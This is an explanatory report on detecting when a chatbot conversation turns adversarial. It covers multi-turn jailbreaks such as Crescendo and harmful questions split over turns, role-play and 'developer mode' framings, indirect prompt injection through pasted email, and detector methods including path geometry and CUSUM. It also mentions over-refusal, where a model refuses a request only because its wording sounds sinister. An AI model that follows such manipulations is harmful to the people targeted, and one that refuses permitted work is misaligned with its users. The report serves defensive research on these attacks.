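# Detecting when a chatbot conversation turns from good faith to adversarial

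## What it means for a conversation to turn adversarial

Detecting adversarial conversations is a task in AI safety and content moderation that involves trying to identify, during a conversation, when a person is manipulating a chatbot or wants its help to hurt someone. Companies that run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude train them to decline harmful requests, and many also run a detector, a separate program that checks conversations for misuse. Plainly harmful opening requests are easy to detect, but detection is harder when a conversation begins with ordinary questions and becomes harmful, or turns out to have been harmful all along, several messages later.

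In this report, a turn is one user message and the chatbot's reply to it. Use is in good faith when the person's stated or evident purpose is their real one and is not to cause harm. Use is adversarial when the person tries to manipulate the chatbot into breaking its rules or seeks its help for a harmful purpose. The transition is the point at which use becomes adversarial or hidden adversarial use becomes visible. These definitions don't depend on the subject of the conversation. For example, a nurse may ask about fatal doses in good faith, and someone may ask for a friendly birthday message to use as bait.

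### An example: training staff against phishing

Suppose a user says they handle computer security at a firm and want to train the staff to resist phishing, which is sending messages that pose as a trusted sender to get passwords or money. The user first asks for an outline of a one-hour course, then which features give a phishing message away, and then how firms run practice exercises, in which employees receive a harmless imitation and learn afterwards whether they fell for it. In the fourth turn, the user asks for a sample message for such an exercise, addressed to all staff. In the fifth, they name someone who does not work at the firm and ask for a version written for that person.

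Any security trainer might send the first four messages. The fifth no longer fits the stated purpose, because staff training doesn't require a message to someone who isn't on the staff. The fifth need not contain hostile language, and it may still have an innocent explanation, such as the recipient being a contractor who has agreed to take part.

### Four histories behind one transcript

The user may have had a change of purpose or a hidden purpose. If their purpose changed, they were sincerely preparing a course for the first four turns, then saw a convincing sample and thought of someone they would like to fool. If it was hidden, there was never a course, and they asked about training only to make the last request look like a small step. The five messages can be word for word the same in both cases.

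Whether an alarm at the third turn is early or false depends on when the user's purpose became adversarial, which logs don't record. If the user changed purpose at the fifth turn, there was nothing to detect before then, and the alarm would have been a mistake about a sincere person, however badly the conversation ended. If the user had a hidden adversarial purpose from the first message, the alarm would have been early, because the replies in the middle of the conversation were already part of the help the user was collecting.

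A conversation can also drift into a sensitive subject without any ill intent. The security trainer might ask at the fifth turn how criminals choose and study a particular victim, because a colleague in accounts has just received a targeted message. The wording resembles that of an attack, but the purpose is still protective. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026 to describe how the company wants its model Claude to behave, gives a starker example. A question about the tactics of people who prey on children could come from such a person or from a worried parent.

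Uncertainty about a user's intent can shrink as the conversation goes on. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) introduced a benchmark of queries that look harmful until the user explains their innocent purpose. It compares a model's first reply with its reply when the same query comes with the full explanation. It also compares longer conversations in which the simulated user clarifies their purpose with ones in which they only protest or make small talk. A detector that can only raise its estimate of adversarial intent would handle users with innocent purposes badly. But an adversarial user can offer the same clarification, and Anthropic warns that people make false claims about themselves to get past a model's rules.

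The remaining possibility is that the author has changed. Someone else may have started typing on a shared computer, while the system still records one account and one conversation. The new author may also be someone who wrote text that the user pastes in. Suppose the trainer pastes in a supplier's email and asks for a summary, and the email contains a hidden line telling the chatbot to write to the named person. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, 2026) points out that instructions planted in outside material can hijack a session even if the attacker never sends a message in it.

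Pasting other people's text is ordinary behaviour. In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) surveyed 906 British adults who used chatbots at least weekly in the summer of 2024. Over a third of those who used chatbots at work shared content they had not created themselves, as did over a third of those who used them in their leisure time. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should treat instructions inside shared material as information, not as commands. OpenAI's revised rules for model behaviour similarly list manipulation by third parties as a separate risk from harmful instructions by users or developers, according to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. A detector that treats all pasted text as the user's own words will blame users for third-party attacks of which they are the victims.

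### Manipulation, harmful purpose and abuse

The definition of adversarial use combines manipulation and a harmful purpose, which often occur separately. Manipulation means trying to get output that the chatbot's rules forbid through pretence, pressure or disguise. It is commonly called jailbreaking, which *RICoTA* (2025), a study of users' attempts to test a chatbot, defines (following earlier work) as manipulating the input to outsmart the safeguards. A harmful purpose means intending to cause harm outside the conversation, and a person who has one may use no tricks. Anthropic's constitution gives the example of a user who openly asks how to whittle a knife so that they can kill their sister.

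Many people manipulate chatbots out of curiosity, with no harmful purpose. Over a quarter of the respondents in Grosse and Ebert's survey had tried to make a chatbot produce something it had refused. About equal numbers did so for entertainment, to explore the chatbot's limits, and to get specific information. The figure probably overstates manipulation, since the survey counted every attempt to overcome a refusal. One respondent was writing a book with a gory scene. Another was sure that the chatbot "had interpreted my input incorrectly and I was doing nothing wrong", and rephrasing a request after a mistaken refusal is hardly manipulation. It is also unclear from the survey how many of those who wanted information had a bad reason for wanting it.

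*Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023), an interview study of people who jailbreak models openly and share their methods, found that curiosity and play were among their main motives and that, by their own account, they had no wish to do harm. The paper notes that interviewees would be unlikely to disclose illegal activity. People who publish their jailbreaks are also the least likely to be using them for crime, so the study shows that harmless jailbreakers exist but gives little evidence of how common they are.

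Signs of manipulation are therefore weak evidence of a harmful purpose, and their absence is weak evidence of innocence. Some defences take this into account. The one in *Proactive defense against LLM Jailbreak* (2025) uses a language model to analyse the user's intent over the whole conversation, and the model's instructions include a warning that both malicious and benign requests may contain jailbreak patterns. The curious tester still counts as adversarial under the definitions above, because they are trying to get the chatbot past its rules. But they are much less dangerous than the fraudster who asks politely, and a sensible response would treat the two differently.

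Users insult, threaten and sexually harass chatbots, and *RICoTA* lists offensiveness towards human-like agents among the older, more predictable forms of attack. This abuse is not adversarial in the sense defined here if the user wants nothing forbidden and threatens nobody outside the conversation. A filter for toxic language would flag someone who swears after a third unhelpful answer, who may only be a frustrated customer, but it would pass the request in the phishing example, because that user is courteous throughout. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) likewise notes that jailbreaks frequently contain no explicit toxicity.

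### Why intent is always an inference

Neither a detector nor a human reviewer can observe a user's intent. Both estimate it from the text of the conversation and some traces of behaviour, such as how the user reacts to a refusal. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) trains safety classifiers on descriptions of what users are trying to do, and its annotators judge from a prompt whether such a description is right. The labels a detector learns from are therefore also someone's interpretation of a text.

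Small changes in wording can determine whether a model treats a request as adversarial. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which OpenAI researchers gave the company's o3 model two versions of a technical question about setting off a pyrotechnic material. Both versions asked for exactly the same information, but the model answered one in full, treating it as an engineering problem, and flatly refused the other, whose phrasing sounded slightly more sinister. The researchers later had a model classify about 9,000 safety-related ChatGPT prompts as benign, dual-use (legitimate on its face but open to harmful use) or malicious, based on the prompt alone. They call intent "relatively subjective" and report that their classifier leaned towards suspicion. They trained models to keep the answer safe whatever the user's intent, which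 reduces the damage from a wrong guess. The models must still judge intent, however, because under the researchers' policy they should refuse even general information to a person who announces a plan to do harm.

Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message, and to choose the reply that works best as a policy for all of them. A risk score also describes a group of possible users. It estimates what share of the people who might have produced this conversation are adversarial, but not whether this particular user is one of them. Nearly all of 1,000 people who send the first four messages of the phishing example are presumably what they claim to be. That number is far lower among 1,000 people who send all five, though a few will have a contractor who agreed to take part.

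An open statement of harmful intent comes closest to direct evidence that a user is adversarial, but the adversarial users who matter most for detection don't make such statements. When a user does make one, Anthropic allows Claude to stay wary for the rest of the conversation, even if the user says they were joking.

### Why scoring single messages is not enough

A stateless detector scores the *t*-th message, *x*ₜ, as *f*(*x*ₜ), so a given message always receives the same score, whatever came before it. "Could you adapt that for" followed by a name is harmless after a cover letter and alarming after a sample phishing message, but no stateless detector can distinguish the two cases. A stateful detector could, because its score, *f*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₜ), depends on the whole conversation so far.

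People can exploit the gap on purpose. In a multi-turn attack, someone tries to obtain forbidden help by spreading the request over several messages that each look harmless. *Speak Out of Turn* (Zhou, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) was an early systematic test of this. The researchers took 520 harmful questions from a standard test set, broke each by hand into a few milder ones, and put these to five commercial models over successive turns. GPT-4 judged each dialogue as a whole and rated between 23 percent (for Claude 2) and 81 percent (for Gemini Pro) of them harmful. When the researchers asked the original questions outright, the figure never passed 0.6 percent. When they combined the milder questions into one message, it was between 6 and 22 percent, so spreading the questions over turns had an effect beyond that of the softer wording. OpenAI's moderation filter flagged between 0 and 14 percent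 of the hand-made multi-turn dialogues.

Those models are long out of date and the percentages are only of historical interest, but the mechanism has lasted. *THRD* (2026), a more recent defence against multi-turn attacks, observes that a reply that helps a little seldom breaks a rule by itself, but such a reply can be a sign of where the conversation is heading. Some attackers also divide the work between separate conversations, which is why Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, distinguish detectors that see one turn, one session or several linked sessions.

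A detector can have access to the whole conversation and still use it poorly. Zhou and colleagues also ran Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, on complete dialogues, and it marked only 9 to 20 percent of the hand-made ones as unsafe. GPT-4 had judged them more severely, and when the researchers checked some of the cases themselves, they agreed with GPT-4, which suggests that Llama Guard missed a great deal. Sheta and colleagues tested a detector that reads signals inside the language model. It was best at telling attacks from real harmless conversations when it scored one user message at a time, and it did worse the more history they gave it. They suspect that the harmless messages dilute the signal. On a second model the order reversed, but there the detector was hardly better than chance at any setting. Some attacks can't be detected without the history, but a detector that has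 it must still find the few turns that reveal the attack.

### Measuring a detector

To act on a risk score, an operator picks a threshold and flags every conversation that scores above it. The table gives invented counts for a detector tested on 1,000 conversations, 100 of them adversarial.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Good-faith | 45 | 855 | 900 |
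| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of adversarial conversations that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 80 percent. The false positive rate is the share of good-faith conversations that it wrongly flags, here 45 of 900, or 5 percent. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are adversarial, here 80 of 125, or 64 percent. More than a third of the flagged conversations are therefore in good faith, even though the detector flags only 5 percent of all good-faith conversations. Precision also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all conversations that are adversarial. In real use, the base rate is far below the 10 percent assumed here.

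F1 combines precision and recall in one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the table, F1 is 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / 1.44, or about 0.71. The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of the two values, so a detector cannot get a high F1 by flagging everybody. Hu and colleagues' detector reached a precision of 95.9 percent, a recall of 92.1 percent and an F1 of 0.94 on 14,038 test conversations. F1 leaves out the 855 good-faith conversations in the table that the detector correctly let pass, and it gives a missed attack the same weight as a false accusation, which an operator may not want.

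All these figures depend on the threshold. Lowering it raises recall and usually the false positive rate. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance across all thresholds. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold varies, and the area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen good-faith one. The table gives 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs, and AUROC is the share that the detector orders correctly, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect ordering, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

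A high AUROC can be misleading. Sheta and colleagues scored 537 human-written attacks against 183 harmless conversations generated by a language model on subjects such as cooking and travel, and obtained an AUROC of 0.98. The AUROC was only 0.76 when they compared the same attacks with 2,000 harmless conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot logs. The threshold that had worked on the generated conversations flagged more than 90 percent of the harmless WildChat conversations.

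## Warning signs in a conversation and their innocent counterparts

Sincere users also produce all of the common signs of adversarial use. A stateless detector can detect signs that appear within a single message, but those that appear only across messages, such as a request made again after a refusal, require a stateful detector.

Much of the evidence about attackers comes from people whom researchers asked to attack. For *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues gave 48 master's students in Rome two-hour sessions to try to break the rules of a small Italian language model, then sorted the 1,364 resulting conversations by technique. The techniques include role play, claims of special privilege, fictional framing and repeated requests. Since every participant was attacking, the collection can't show how often sincere users do the same things. Designing a detector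 requires that figure too, because a sign is informative only to the extent that it is more common in attacks than in sincere conversations.

### Signs within one message

An adversarial user may try to redefine the chatbot's role by asking it to answer as someone else, such as a criminal or an AI without restrictions, hoping the character will ignore the chatbot's rules. Giarrusso and colleagues count role play among the most used techniques and note that attackers often combine it with others. Sincere users also assign roles. A language learner may ask the chatbot to play a waiter so they can practice ordering. An undergraduate in *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) asked ChatGPT why it was qualified to be a community assistant in a residence hall, apparently to see a sample interview answer.

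Role-play is more suspicious when the role exempts the chatbot from its usual rules. A chatbot can play a waiter or a job applicant without such an exemption. Some attackers tell the chatbot that it is running in a developer mode, or that someone has already freed it from its restrictions. Ordinary tasks rarely require such claims, though curious testers make them too.

A claim of authority that nobody can check is harder to interpret, because many users who say they are nurses, police officers or teachers are telling the truth. *Useless but Safe?* describes a user who asks how to impersonate a public figure on social media and, after a refusal, explains that they are taking a marketing course. A fraudster could give the same explanation. On its own, the claim should move a risk score only as far as is justified by the share of people in that context who make it truthfully.

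Later messages can help test a user's claim about their profession, since a real profession makes some requests likely and others odd. In the phishing example, the fifth message was an odd request for a staff trainer to make.

### Signs that exist only in the sequence

In Crescendo, a much-studied kind of multi-turn attack, the user narrows from general questions to operational detail. Ozmen and Majumdar (2026), in *PSYCHOPASS*, describe an attacker who begins with background, builds each request on the chatbot's last reply, and reveals the real aim only when it looks like a natural next step. Ordinary learners also narrow their questions. Someone new to baking might ask what sourdough is, then how fermentation works, then what quantities and temperatures to use. Hu and colleagues therefore included harmless conversations with growing complexity, polite follow-ups or unusual length as hard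 negatives in their detector's training data. Narrowing is a useful warning sign when the user asks for details that a harmful purpose would require but the stated purpose doesn't.

Attackers also reword requests that a chatbot has refused. After a refusal, the software that ran Ozmen and Majumdar's attacks automatically discarded the last exchange and sent a reworded message in its place. But ordinary users often reword their requests too. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the first in 109 real conversations. In the later parts of long conversations, more than half of these messages contained feedback on the previous reply. Most of that feedback was negative, and rephrasing the request is one of the study's four categories of negative feedback.

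Refusals caused little of this rewording. They made up less than 3 percent of the replies that Liu and colleagues sampled, and they were about as common before complaints as elsewhere. People mostly reworded their requests because the chatbot had answered badly, so a detector that counts rewordings without checking whether a refusal came first will mostly count reactions to bad answers.

Users often have innocent reasons for rewording a request after a refusal. When ChatGPT told the student with the interview question that, as a language model, it had no personal qualifications, the student asked how they could answer the question, got an outline, and then asked for a sample response. Some programmers in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) likewise changed their request to something the model could do, while others insisted that it could do what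 it had just declined. What the user changes may be more informative than the fact that they tried again, because a person who wants forbidden content needs to describe the same content differently rather than change the task as the student did. This distinction is imperfect too, since a sincere user who thinks the chatbot has misunderstood will also ask for the same thing in other words.

A fictional or professional frame that appears only after a refusal looks suspicious because the user seems to have invented the novel or research project when the plain request failed. But people seldom explain themselves before they know they need to. The survey respondent who was writing a gory scene had no reason to expect a refusal, and mentioning the book is the obvious thing to do after one.

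*Useless but Safe?* measured how much such explanations help sincere users. The first replies of its 14 models supplied 10.5 to 37.6 percent of the information the user needed. When the simulated user clarified the purpose, the models supplied 37.0 to 75.2 percent over the whole conversation. The harmfulness of the worst reply in the conversation also rose by 0.6 to 2.4 points on a five-point scale, depending on the model. When the user only protested, reworded the request or made small talk, it rose by 0.2 to 1.8 points. Explaining a request gets sincere users more of the help they need, but it also makes models less careful, which gives attackers a reason to offer explanations too.

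The last common sign is a sudden change of topic or tone. Hu and colleagues trained their detector on 903 conversations in which one adversarial message appears late in an otherwise harmless exchange. They also included attacks in which a harmless discussion ends with a demand to recast it as something harmful. A sincere user may change the topic just as abruptly because they keep one chat open all day for unrelated tasks. They may also try a different approach after a request is misunderstood. In *Useless but Safe?*, the user interested in impersonation switches to asking what makes a celebrity's online voice distinctive.

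Attackers may use urgency, capital letters or threats to pressure a model into complying. Sincere users apply pressure too, often because of what the chatbot has just done. When ChatGPT told a student that it couldn't see two pages of a colouring book, the student replied with a one-word insult and left. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) found that when a chatbot repeats a refusal word for word, users escalate or stop.

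In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people rate a series of correct answers, false answers and, in most groups, refusals. They were less satisfied with refusals than with false answers, even though they recognised the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. Giving a reason for the refusal helped only when refusals were rare. The chatbot in this experiment refused because it lacked information, so people may react differently to a refusal on safety grounds.

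A warmer tone can also be a warning sign. Liu and colleagues found that some users praised a model for answering requests it should have declined, and that people trying to jailbreak it used praise as encouragement. But users who are simply grateful write much the same messages.

### A conversation as a path

These sequence signs are hard to turn into rules, so some researchers instead measure the course of the whole conversation. They use an encoder, a program that turns each message into a vector, a list of numbers that can serve as the coordinates of a point. A good encoder places messages with similar meanings close together. A conversation of *n* messages then becomes a path through the points *v*₁, *v*₂, …, *v*ₙ, and researchers can describe its shape with ordinary geometry.

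The length of the path is the sum of the distances between neighbouring messages:

L = ‖*v*₂ − *v*₁‖ + ‖*v*₃ − *v*₂‖ + … + ‖*v*ₙ − *v*ₙ₋₁‖

Net displacement is the straight-line distance from the first message to the last:

D = ‖*v*ₙ − *v*₁‖

Directness is the ratio of the two. It equals 1 for a path that runs straight from start to finish and approaches 0 for one that wanders and ends near its start:

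η = D / L

Curvature measures how sharply the path turns. Write *u*ᵢ = *v*ᵢ₊₁ − *v*ᵢ for the *i*-th step and θᵢ for the angle between that step and the next. Curvature is the average of these angles:

cos θᵢ = (*u*ᵢ · *u*ᵢ₊₁) / (‖*u*ᵢ‖ ‖*u*ᵢ₊₁‖)

κ = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₙ₋₂) / (n − 2)

Real encoders use hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. The table compares two invented conversations of four messages each.

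| Conversation | Points | L | D | η | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0), (2, 1) | 3 | 2.24 | 0.75 | 45° |
| B | (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1) | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 90° |

Both paths have three steps of length 1. Conversation A goes straight on and then turns 90 degrees, so its average angle is 45 degrees, and it ends at a distance of √5 from its start. Conversation B turns 90 degrees twice and ends at a distance of 1 from its start.

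Attackers and innocent users can both produce either shape. A patient attack that narrows towards its goal might look like A, but so might a series of lessons. B might come from idle browsing, or from someone who drops a refused request and returns to it indirectly. Shifting or rotating the whole path also leaves all four measures unchanged, so a conversation that leads to a recipe for bread can have the same values as one that leads to a recipe for poison. Shape can reveal an attack only if attackers move in a characteristic way whatever their goal.

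The measures also depend on how long the conversation lasts. If A continues to a fifth message at (2, 2), L rises from 3 to 4, D rises to 2.83 and η falls to 0.71. Path length never decreases as messages arrive, so it partly reflects the number of messages.

### CivicShield's six features

Patil (2026), in *CivicShield*, proposes a defence for government chatbots that combines the shape of the path with its destination. One layer of the defence looks for unusual conversations. It computes six features for each:

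- the mean adversarial score of the turns
- the highest adversarial score
- the variance of the adversarial scores, which is large when a conversation starts mildly and escalates
- the average drift in topic per turn
- the curvature of the path
- the number of turns

The adversarial score comes from comparisons with two sets of 15 reference sentences. One set is about hacking, data theft and manipulating chatbots, and the other is about government services. The encoder turns each set into an average vector. For each message, let *a* be the similarity to the hostile average, *g* the similarity to the government average, and *d* the distance from the average of the conversation so far. Similarity here is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. The score is:

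0.25 *a* + 0.40 max(0, *a* − *g*) + 0.35 min(1, *d*)

A message scores high if it resembles talk of hacking, resembles it more than it resembles a question about public services, and differs from what came before. Because the hostile reference sentences are about computer security, the score can miss other kinds of abuse. Patil found that a request for a sexist email about a colleague had a similarity of only 0.11 to the hostile average. A security trainer with honest intentions would probably come much closer to that average than a harasser would.

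Patil then needed a definition of unusual. The baseline consists of 150 harmless conversations, from which the detector takes the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of each feature. It flags a new conversation if at least one feature *x* exceeds its usual value by more than two standard deviations:

*x* > μ + 2σ

This rule would produce a fair number of false alarms even if it worked as intended. About 2.3 percent of values in a normal distribution lie that far above the mean, so the chance that at least one of six independent features does is 1 − 0.977⁶, or about 13 percent. CivicShield's features are not independent, since three of them summarise the same scores, but the estimate is close to the observed rate. The detector flagged 16 of the 150 harmless conversations (10.7 percent), even though those same conversations had set the baseline. People who write differently from the baseline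 could be flagged more often. Patil mentions that the ordinary way of talking of non-native speakers and users with cognitive disabilities might set off the alarm.

The six features flagged 39 of 40 Crescendo attacks and all 30 attacks of a slower kind, in which the topic drifts over about 20 turns. But Patil wrote or generated every multi-turn conversation in the test. The 1,066 test items taken from public benchmarks, out of 1,436 in total, were all single messages. The source of the test items can affect the results considerably. Patil compared the two sources only for single messages, and the complete system detected 70 percent of the imitation requests in the style of one benchmark, JailbreakBench, but 47 percent of the real ones.

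The home-made conversations also differed in length, with 3 to 10 turns in the harmless ones, 10 to 15 in the Crescendo attacks and 18 to 25 in the slow attacks. The number of turns was also one of the features. If the lengths of the harmless conversations were spread evenly from 3 to 10 turns, their mean would be 6.5 and their standard deviation about 2.3, and the rule would flag every conversation of 12 turns or more, whatever its content. It would catch all of the slow attacks and many of the Crescendo attacks, but it would also flag a citizen with a complicated benefits claim, which Patil expects to take more than 15 turns.

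The features probably carry some information besides length, since they flagged 14 of 20 hybrid attacks, which averaged only 6.4 turns. But across all 716 adversarial items, they caught just one that CivicShield's other layers had missed. Patil's headline false positive rate for the system is 2.9 percent after the system separates flags from blocks. That rate is low largely because 570 of the 720 harmless items are single messages, none of which the system blocked. Among the other 150, which are conversations, the rate is 14 percent.

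### PsychoPass and the effect of length

Ozmen and Majumdar examined the problem of length. Their system, PsychoPass, uses only the geometry of the path, without reference sentences. For data, they had a small language model carry out 7,525 Crescendo attacks on four target models, while a judge model scored how far each reply satisfied the harmful goal. An attack ended as a success once the score passed 0.8, or as a failure if that didn't happen within eight turns. Just under 70 percent succeeded.

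The researchers encoded each message in two ways. One used a neural network trained to capture meaning, and the other weighted the message's words by how distinctive they were. The encoded messages in a conversation form a path, and the researchers computed its length, displacement and directness, the average step and its variability, and how far the path circles back. They also measured how individual coordinates change over time, such as the longest stretch over which a coordinate never rises. They did all this for the full conversation, for the attacker's messages alone and for the replies alone. The researchers then trained two standard classifiers on 80 percent of the conversations to predict whether an attack would succeed, and tested them on the rest.

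The classifiers reached a nearly perfect AUROC of 0.991 because failed and successful attacks differed in length. Every failed attack lasted eight turns, since failure meant reaching the turn limit, while successful attacks averaged 3.3 turns. A classifier that only counted turns could do nearly as well. When Ozmen and Majumdar removed the number of turns from the features, the result barely changed because path length became the most important feature.

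For a fair comparison, the researchers kept only the 2,926 attacks that reached a sixth turn and cut each to its first six turns. The AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70, depending on the encoder and the classifier. Precision was about 30 percent, compared with a success rate of 22 percent across all the shortened attacks. The word-based encoder did at least as well as the neural one, which suggests that a monitor of this kind could run with little computing power.

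Ozmen and Majumdar also estimated how much of the original result was due to length. They assumed that the features of successful and failed attacks follow normal distributions with the same spread. The separation between the two groups, *d*′, is then the distance between their means in standard deviations, and it determines the AUROC:

AUROC = Φ(*d*′ / √2)

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.991 corresponds to a separation of 3.35, and one of 0.70 to a separation of 0.74. If length and shape contribute independently, the squares of their separations add up:

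3.35² = *d*′(length)² + 0.74²

The separation due to length is therefore about 3.27, and length accounts for 95 percent of the squared total. The exact percentage is less reliable than the general conclusion, because the figure for shape comes from a selected part of the data. The paper's percentages imply that the full set contains about 5,240 successful attacks, of which only about 640 reached a sixth turn. The length-equalised test includes nearly all the failures but leaves out the quick successes, which make up almost nine in ten of all successes.

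The researchers then tested how early the remaining signal appears by removing turns from the end of the six-turn conversations and retraining the classifiers on what was left. For comparison, they ran Meta's Llama Guard 4 on the same shortened conversations. The table gives the AUROC for logistic regression, the simpler of the two classifiers, with the word-based encoder.

| Turns visible | PsychoPass | Llama Guard 4 |
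|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.697 | 0.575 |
| 5 | 0.668 | 0.522 |
| 4 | 0.648 | 0.494 |
| 3 | 0.630 | 0.512 |
| 2 | 0.609 | 0.488 |

After only two turns, PsychoPass does better than chance. The signal is weak, but it appears at least four turns before any of these attacks succeeded. It is weaker with fewer turns, which agrees with the finding in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) that early attack turns are harder than late ones to distinguish in a model's internal representations. Llama Guard's poor result is unsurprising, because Meta built it to recognise harmful content, and attacks that succeed at the sixth turn or later should contain little of it in their first two turns.

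Every conversation in Ozmen and Majumdar's data is an attack, and their classifiers learned to separate attacks that succeed from attacks that fail. Their experiment therefore doesn't support their conclusion that a monitor of this kind could flag jailbreaks in progress from the first four turns, with an AUROC of about 0.65. To detect adversarial use, a system must separate both successful and failed attacks from sincere conversations, but PsychoPass learns to give failed attacks a low score.

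The score a sincere conversation would get is also unknown. The researchers suggest that some of the surviving features, such as the long stretches without a rise in a coordinate, reflect a target model that gradually stops resisting. A chatbot helping a sincere student has no request to resist, but its increasingly detailed replies might trace the same path. If so, the monitor would flag the conversations in which the chatbot was most useful.

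Even when predicting success, the classifiers may rely partly on which model is answering, not just on the attacker's course. Attacks succeeded 48 percent of the time against the most resistant of the four target models and 81 percent against the least. Each model has its own writing style, and the features include the path of its replies, so the classifiers could have learned to tell the models apart. Training them on three of the models and testing them on the fourth would show how much this matters.

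The recorded paths also omit one of the more useful signs, a refusal followed by a reworded request. When a target refused and the attacking software rephrased its request, the researchers kept only the version that let the conversation continue. A monitor in real use would see both the refusal and the rewording. To test whether geometry can then tell attackers from sincere users, researchers would need good-faith conversations of the same length and on the same subjects as the attacks, including some in which the user rewords a request after a mistaken refusal.

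## Adding up weak evidence from turn to turn

The messages of a multi-turn attack may score 0.25, then 0.40, then 0.55, and never reach the operator's 0.7 threshold for action. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, call this build-up conversational risk accumulation. To catch it, a stateful detector needs a rule for combining scores across turns.

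### Why averaging fails

Averaging the scores doesn't help, because an average can't exceed the highest score. Corll (2026) points out in *Peak + Accumulation* that this is true even if later turns get more weight. If every message scores 0.5, the average is 0.5 after one message and after twenty.

Corll proposes a different formula for firewalls that search messages for suspicious phrases without running a language model. It takes the highest score of any turn and adds 0.45 times the share of messages that contain a suspicious phrase. It adds more when the phrases are of several kinds, when scores rise steadily and when messages nearly repeat. A conversation of four messages that each score 0.5 for the same kind of phrase then totals 0.95. In a test on 10,654 conversations, the formula caught 90.8 percent of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2 percent of the rest. But nearly all the attacks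 were built from the kinds of sentences that the firewall searches for. The formula caught none of the attacks in two other collections, in which the attackers used innocuous language.

The formula can also miss a late transition, because the share of suspicious messages is itself an average over the whole conversation. If twenty ordinary messages come before the same four suspicious ones, the share falls from 1 to one sixth and the total falls from 0.95 to 0.575, below the firewall's threshold of 0.7. A detector must be able to ignore earlier ordinary messages to catch a conversation that turns adversarial halfway through.

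### Change-point detection and the cumulative sum

Statisticians have studied change-point detection since the first half of the twentieth century, mostly for factories. In this problem, a stream of noisy readings comes from one source and may, at some unknown moment, start coming from another. The aim is to detect the change quickly with few false alarms. For a chatbot, the readings are risk scores and the change is the transition from good-faith to adversarial use. If the user had a hidden purpose from the start, the change came before the first reading.

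*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with readings that average 0 for the first 500 and 0.1 afterwards, with a standard deviation of 1 throughout. The shift is too small to see in a plot of the readings. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) method detected it 60 readings after it happened. Halving the alarm level would have sped up detection, but it would also have caused a false alarm at reading 112.

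The statistician E. S. Page published CUSUM in 1954. It converts each reading *x* into a piece of evidence, the log-likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the reading is under the new source (*f*₁) and under the old one (*f*₀):

ℓ(*x*) = ln( *f*₁(*x*) / *f*₀(*x*) )

This number is negative on average before the change and positive on average after it. CUSUM adds up the evidence but never lets the total fall below zero, and it raises an alarm when the total reaches a level *A*:

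*G*ₜ = max(0, *G*ₜ₋₁ + ℓ(*x*ₜ)), starting from *G*₀ = 0

Without the floor at zero, a long innocent stretch would push the total far below zero, and evidence of a later attack would first have to make up the deficit. The floor also helps to estimate when the change happened. *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026), a set of lecture notes on factory monitoring, estimates that the change came just after the total was last at zero. A person reviewing a flagged conversation could start reading there.

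### A worked example

The operator of a chatbot doesn't know *f*₀ and *f*₁ but does have a risk score *r*ₜ for each turn. SafeDream, a detector that Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, built around CUSUM, uses the log-odds of the score instead and subtracts a baseline *k*:

*G*ₜ = max(0, *G*ₜ₋₁ + log-odds(*r*ₜ) − *k*), where log-odds(*r*) = ln( *r* / (1 − *r*) )

Log-odds are 0 for a score of 0.5, negative for lower scores and positive for higher ones. Bayes' theorem justifies the substitution. If *r*ₜ is an accurate probability that a message is adversarial, its log-odds equal the log-likelihood ratio plus the log-odds of the share of adversarial messages in the data the score is based on. Subtracting the second term recovers Page's formula.

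The table shows two invented conversations with *k* = −1.5 and an alarm level of 3. "Step" is the score's log-odds minus *k*, which is how much the sum would change if it had no floor.

| Turn | Rising scores | Step | Sum | One high score | Step | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | −0.70 | 0 | 0.10 | −0.70 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.15 | −0.23 | 0 | 0.15 | −0.23 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | +0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 | +1.91 | 1.91 |
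| 4 | 0.40 | +1.09 | 1.50 | 0.12 | −0.49 | 1.41 |
| 5 | 0.55 | +1.70 | 3.20 | 0.10 | −0.70 | 0.72 |
| 6 | 0.65 | +2.12 | 5.32 | 0.15 | −0.23 | 0.48 |

In the first conversation, the sum passes 3 at turn 5 and raises an alarm, although no message reaches a single-message threshold of 0.7. In the second, one message scores 0.60, higher than any message in the first five turns of the first conversation, but the harmless messages after it bring the sum back down. A sincere user who words one question badly would therefore not trigger an alarm.

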